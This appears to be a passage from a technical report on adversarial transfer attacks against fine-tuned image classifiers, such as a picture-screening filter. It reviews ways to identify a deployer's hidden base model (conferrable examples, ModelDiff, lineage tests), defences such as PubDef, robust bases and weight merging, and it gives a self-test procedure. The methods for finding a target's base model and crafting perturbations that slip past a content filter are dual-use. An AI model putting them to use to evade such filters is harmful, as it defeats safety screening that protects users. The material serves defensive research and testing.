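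Cursor's experience suggests that deployers may not be able to keep their base model secret for long. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi. Users then found references to Kimi and pressed the company, which confirmed the connection.

Other companies may also know which base model a deployer uses. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said Cursor used Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership, with Fireworks hosting the model. Some licences require contact with the model's developer. Under the Kimi K3 licence, also quoted by Willison (2026), a company that runs a "Model as a Service" business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. That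 clause doesn't require the company to name its base model publicly, but Moonshot would know. The terms are stricter than those of earlier Kimi models, so a company should check the licence for the exact version it uses.

Even if nobody discloses which pretrained model a deployer fine-tuned, the finished model's outputs can reveal it. Wang and colleagues identified the pretrained models behind image classifiers with a few queries when the developer had trained only the last layer. Other tests work after more extensive changes, and some of them use adversarial examples.

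### Adversarial examples that only relatives share

In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting*, the aim is to help a model's owner find out whether someone has copied it. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, look for perturbed images that make the original model and its copies give the same wrong answer, but that independently trained models answer differently. They call such images conferrable. If t is the original model's wrong answer, an image's score is

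(share of copies that answer t) × (1 − share of independent models that answer t)

The score is 1 if every copy and no independent model gives that answer.

To make the images, Lukas and colleagues trained 18 copies of the original model on CIFAR-10 with labels that model had assigned, and 18 independent models with the true labels. They then perturbed images to raise the score on these 36 models. The original model's owner keeps the images that score at least 0.95, sends them to a suspect model and counts how often it gives the expected wrong answers.

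Smaller perturbations were better at separating copies from independent models, because larger ones work on more models of both kinds. With a budget of 0.01 on pixel values from 0 to 1, new copies gave the original's wrong answer 85% of the time and new independent models did so 42% of the time. At 0.15, the rates were 98% and 75%. An attacker who can use large perturbations has less need to know which base model the deployer fine-tuned.

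With 100 images and a budget of 0.025, the test separated new copies from new independent models perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. An earlier method, IPGuard, scored 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. IPGuard uses images very close to the original model's decision boundary, and these fooled 17.6% of copies and 16.3% of independent models. Katzir and Elovici's boundary attack was also unreliable between seeds, probably for the same reason.

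The conferrable images still caused the expected wrong answer after someone fine-tuned the original on the same task, pruned it (removed its less important weights), or trained a model with a different architecture on the original's answers. Copies that had undergone adversarial training gave the expected wrong answer only 15% of the time.

These results show that two models can share many mistakes without sharing any weights. Copies trained from scratch learned only from the original's answers, yet they repeated many of its mistakes on perturbed images. Independent models trained on the same pictures with the true labels also gave the original's wrong answer more than half the time at a perturbation budget of 0.025. Some of this agreement is expected, since any model is more likely to mistake a cat for a dog than for a lorry. But Lukas and colleagues found significantly less agreement in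 independent models trained on CINIC, a larger collection with the same ten classes, so the shared training data probably mattered too.

A copy's starting weights can weaken this inheritance. When a copy was pretrained on small ImageNet images and then trained on the original's labels for CIFAR-10, the conferrable images no longer identified it. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the pretrained copy learned the task too quickly to pick up the original's weaknesses. That explanation is uncertain, because copies pretrained the same way but trained on CINIC remained identifiable.

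### Tests that reveal ancestry

The images that Lukas and colleagues use are of little help against the screening company, because its answers are "allow" and "block" and its base model's answers are ImageNet categories. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *ModelDiff*, avoid comparing answers directly. They make adversarial versions of ordinary pictures on the base model. For each picture xᵢ and its adversarial version xᵢ′, they then measure how far the perturbation moves a model's output:

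vᵢ = distance between f(xᵢ) and f(xᵢ′)

The list of these distances has the same length for every model, whatever its classes. The cosine similarity between the base's list and the suspect's is high if both models react strongly to the same perturbations and weakly to the rest. To set a threshold, the tester computes the same score for models known to be unrelated and takes the highest.

The benchmark had 144 pairs of related models, all derived from a ResNet18 or a MobileNetV2 pretrained on ImageNet. ModelDiff scored 132 of these pairs (91.7%) correctly, meaning that each scored higher than all 71 of its unrelated control pairs. These included the pairs for every model fine-tuned to recognise flowers or dogs, even when all the weights had been retrained, and for every fine-tuned model that was later pruned or quantised. The 12 failures all involved "stolen" models, which had a different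 architecture and had learned only from another model's outputs.

Adversarial examples were important to this success. In tests on the 84 pairs with a single step between the models, ModelDiff was right only 61% as often when it used ordinary pictures alone. Unrelated classifiers agree on ordinary pictures because they have all learned what a cat looks like, so agreement on those pictures is weak evidence that two models are related.

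Two later methods require the suspect model's weights. Yu and Wang (2024), in *Neural Lineage*, try to identify which of several candidates a model was fine-tuned from. One of their methods starts with a candidate parent and predicts what the child should output:

f_p(x) + ∇f_p(x) · (θ_c − θ_p)

Here f_p(x) is the candidate's output, θ_p and θ_c are the weights of the candidate and the child, and ∇f_p(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If the child came from that candidate, the prediction should be close to the child's actual output. A second method trains a neural network to recognise parents and children from their weights and features. Given seven ResNet18 candidates, it identified the right parent 99.1% of the time and the right great-grandparent 97.8% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing.

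Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, test a single suspected parent. They first construct an artificial model with weights

θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

where θ₀ is the parent's weights before its own training. This model is meant to represent what the child lost or changed in fine-tuning, so combining its features with the child's should recover the parent's features. A small network, trained on known parents and children, does the combining. The method recognised 97% of true relationships in a family of Llama models and 99% in a family of Qwen models, and wrongly matched 2% and 1% of unrelated pairs. Those error rates are low for checking one suspected parent, but a search through 1,000 unrelated public models would still produce 10 to 20 false matches.

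Distilling the child into a small, differently structured network made this test less reliable. The method recognised the relationship 76% of the time if the small network imitated the child fairly well and 36% of the time if it imitated the child poorly. Even in the better case it missed about one in four relationships, so Shang and colleagues overstate the 76% result when they describe it as almost perfect.

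| Test | What the tester needs from the suspect model | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Lukas and colleagues | Answers to queries, with the same classes as the original | Perfect separation of copies and independent models in a small test |
| Li and colleagues (ModelDiff) | Outputs for queries, with any classes | Right for 132 of 144 pairs |
| Yu and Wang | Weights | Right parent 99% of the time |
| Shang and colleagues | Weights | 97% to 99% of relationships found among language models |

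An attacker without the company's weights can use only the first two tests, and ModelDiff is the more practical of these for fine-tuned models. The company could make ModelDiff harder to use by returning only "allow" or "block" instead of detailed scores. The other two tests are more useful to the owner of a base model, who might obtain a suspect's weights through a court.

The tests also help separate the effects of shared weights and shared data. ModelDiff's controls included models trained from scratch on the same flower or dog images as the fine-tuned ones, so it was detecting more than shared fine-tuning data. Its two base models were pretrained on the same data but had different architectures.

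Yu and Wang's comparison is cleaner because all seven candidates were ResNet18 models pretrained on ImageNet. In one test, choosing the candidate whose outputs and features were closest to the child's identified the parent 90% of the time. Choosing by CKA, the similarity measure that ignores rotations, identified it only 76% of the time. Yu and Wang suspect that ignoring rotations removes clues to ancestry, which is consistent with Gupta and colleagues' finding that shared weights preserve the orientation of the features.

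Deployers should assume that a determined attacker can identify their base model, and that keeping it secret will only inconvenience the attacker. But being able to identify the base model does not show how often attacks will transfer. A test for the base model can combine weak evidence from many inputs, whereas an attacker needs the fine-tuned model to fail on a particular input.

### Training against a set of public models

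Sitawarin and colleagues designed PubDef to defend against attackers who use public models for the same task as the target but can't train or fine-tune a surrogate or send the target many queries.

The defence trains the target on a mixture of clean images and perturbed images generated using a few public models. The researchers divided public models into four groups by training method: ordinary training, training to resist blurring and similar corruptions, and adversarial training under each of two kinds of limit on the perturbation. For CIFAR-10, they used one model from each group. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they left out one of the adversarially trained groups because it had too few public models.

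Training one model against all the chosen attacks works better than training several models against one attack each. In a small example, researchers used four public models as surrogates for crafting attacks and trained four targets, each to resist attacks from one surrogate. If the defender picks a target at random and the attacker picks a surrogate at random, both with the best possible probabilities, the defender's accuracy is 73.0%. A single target trained against all four surrogates had an accuracy of at least 90.4% against each.

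The main tests used 24 public models and 11 attack methods. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under the most successful of these attacks.

| Dataset and measure | No defence | General adversarial training | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 96.3% | 85.3% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10, under attack | 0.0% | 68.8% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 81.5% | 68.8% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-100, under attack | 0.0% | 32.8% | 50.8% |
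| ImageNet, clean | 80.4% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, under attack | 0.0% | 36.2% | 63.0% |

The defence also worked against public models and attack methods it hadn't trained on. On ImageNet, its lowest accuracy was 70.6% against the attacks used in training and 63.0% against all attacks tested. Training on all 24 models instead of four raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack by only about 1 point and lowered accuracy on clean images by about 1 point. Leaving out a whole group of models had a much larger effect. For example, accuracy under attack fell by about 32 points without the corruption-resistant model.

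These results suggest that a shared training method can matter more to transfer than a shared architecture. Perturbations made on different adversarially trained models had an average cosine similarity of 0.23 to 0.24, higher than the similarity between perturbations from models in different groups. A few well-chosen models can therefore represent many others. But the groups were chosen partly by trial and error, so they may not be the best groups for models trained for other tasks.

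PubDef's protection depends heavily on what the attacker can do. Projected gradient descent, which requires access to the weights, reduced PubDef's accuracy to zero. The Square attack, which only queries the model, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.1% to 8.8% with 1,000 queries. Adding random noise to each input raised accuracy under the Square attack to 75.6%, but lowered clean accuracy to 92.6%.

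This is a serious limitation for a company that sells access. Sitawarin and colleagues had in mind tasks such as authentication, where one failed attempt can expose the attacker. But the screening company's customers send pictures all day, and an attacker could become a customer. The company would need to limit or monitor queries as well as train with PubDef.

The attacker may also have the base model that the company fine-tuned, which would be more useful than a public model for the same task. The company can include perturbations made on that base when training with PubDef, and Nafez and colleagues' results for speech recognisers suggest that this would help greatly. An attacker who fine-tunes surrogates from the base is harder to stop, and Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that someone with enough money and data could get around PubDef this way.

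The training is fairly cheap because the public models never change, so the company can make the perturbations once and reuse them. If T is the time for one pass of general adversarial training, N passes take N × T, whereas PubDef takes about

16T + 0.2 × N × T

For 50 passes, that is 26T instead of 50T. The 16T is needed only once, so training several versions of the model saves more.

### Starting from a robust base

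The company could choose a base model that had undergone adversarial training, rather than defending only the finished model. This is meant to protect against a stronger attacker, who has the finished model's weights.

There is a simple reason to expect robustness to survive if the company trains only a new head. Suppose that no perturbation within the budget can move the backbone's features by more than a distance B. As in the earlier account of feature displacement, let wᵢ and wⱼ be the head's weights for the correct class and a wrong one. A perturbation can then reduce the correct class's lead by at most

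‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ × B

For example, if B = 0.5 and ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ = 4, the lead can fall by at most 2, so every picture whose correct answer leads by more than 2 is safe, whatever the attacker knows.

This limit also shows how a new head can lose the benefit of the base's robustness. If the head has large weights, or separates violent pictures from harmless ones by only a narrow margin, even a small displacement can change the answer. Adversarial training usually doesn't give a proven value for B, so the company would have to estimate it by attacking the backbone.

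Full fine-tuning removes the guarantee. With r(x) again standing for the change that fine-tuning makes, the perturbation can now move the features by as much as

B + ‖r(x + δ) − r(x)‖

Ordinary fine-tuning does not ensure that the second term stays small. It may stay small if the company trains briefly on similar pictures, but there is more reason for concern if the new task is very different.

Deployers who want robustness guarantees have a reason to keep the backbone fixed, but those facing an attacker who has only the base model have a reason to change it. Keeping the original weights preserves the base's robustness along with any weaknesses the attacker can find in it. In the *Downstream Transfer Attack* experiments, some of an adversarially trained base's robustness seems to have survived fine-tuning, yet a universal attack still worked better after LoRA than after full fine-tuning.

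The main drawback of an adversarially trained base model is lower accuracy. In Sitawarin and colleagues' comparison, the adversarially trained ImageNet classifier was 17 points less accurate on clean pictures than the undefended one. The loss on another task could be smaller, because fine-tuning may recover some of it. The company should fine-tune both kinds of base model and compare the results before choosing the robust one.

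Adversarial training may be worthwhile even if the company lacks the resources to make a model robust to strong attacks. In Lukas and colleagues' study, the adversarially trained copies averaged 89.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as the original's 89.3%, and lost most of the weaknesses that could be used to identify other copies. Those copies had not inherited the original's weights, so this is only indirect evidence about fine-tuned models.

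### Merging several fine-tuned models

A company with several models fine-tuned from one base can merge them by averaging their weights. Neyshabur and colleagues found that the merged models often work about as well as the originals. Merging needs no further training, so it would be an attractive defence if it removed the individual models' weaknesses.

There is little reason to expect it to remove weaknesses inherited from the base. If θ₀ is the base's weights and Δᵢ is the change made by fine-tuning model i, the average of k models is

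θ₀ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ)/k

Each model's weights are θ₀ plus a change from fine-tuning. Averaging the models keeps θ₀ but partly cancels the changes. If four changes have the same length and are at right angles to each other, their average is half as long as each one, so the merged model is closer to the attacker's base than any of the models that went into it.

Distance between weights is only a rough guide to transfer, so this argument doesn't prove that merging makes attacks from the base more successful. Merging could also weaken an attack made on a single fine-tuned relative if it averages out that relative's peculiarities. But the company shouldn't count merging as a precaution unless it tests the merged model itself, not just the separate models, and finds a benefit.

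### A test the company can run

Before release, a deployer can attack its own model as an outsider would. It has an advantage over most researchers because it knows exactly how it trained the model and can train closely related models.

1. Choose several hundred pictures, preferably more, that the target classifies correctly. Fix the perturbation budget and use the same attacks throughout.
2. Attack the public base by displacing its features, which requires no knowledge of the company's classes.
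3. Fine-tune several relatives from the base with different seeds, data and amounts of retraining. Attack each one, then attack all of them jointly.
4. Repeat the attacks on unrelated surrogates. These should have the same architecture as the base but separately pretrained weights, and the company should fine-tune them in the same way as the relatives.
5. Test random noise of the same strength, and attack the target directly using its weights.

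The unrelated surrogates are the control, and the direct attack on the target checks whether the test is valid. If an attack fails even when it uses the target's weights, its failure when built on other surrogates is weak evidence about transfer.

The results might look like this, with made-up numbers:

| Surrogate | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| None (random noise) | 2% |
| Three unrelated models, average | 9% |
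| Public base | 31% |
| Three relatives, average | 24% |
| Best single relative | 38% |
| All three relatives jointly | 52% |
| The target itself | 97% |

Here, using the public base instead of an unrelated model raises the transfer rate by 22 points. The seven single surrogates average about 19%, but an attacker who fine-tunes a few related models can succeed 52% of the time, so the company should report the worst result alongside the average. If attackers can try many versions of a picture, it should also report how often at least one version works, as Mamede and colleagues did.

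The company should also try several attack methods, because a newer or more complicated attack isn't always a harder test. In Sitawarin and colleagues' experiments, the attack that worked best against their ImageNet model combined several techniques for improving transfer, and its surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, the same architecture as the target. But plain projected gradient descent usually did better than average.

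Even if none of 300 adversarial pictures fools the target, the true transfer rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, someone who uploads 10,000 such pictures would get about 100 past the filter. The number of pictures the company needs to test therefore depends on how many failures it can tolerate.

Testing a larger sample can't rule out a better attack. On one fully fine-tuned vision-language model, the ordinary attack almost always failed, but the Simulated Ensemble Attack, built on the same base model, usually worked. A low score also doesn't measure the risk from attackers who query the model repeatedly or obtain its weights, as PubDef's results under those conditions show. The score applies only to the version tested, so the company needs to repeat the test if it retrains the model, merges it with another or moves to a new base.
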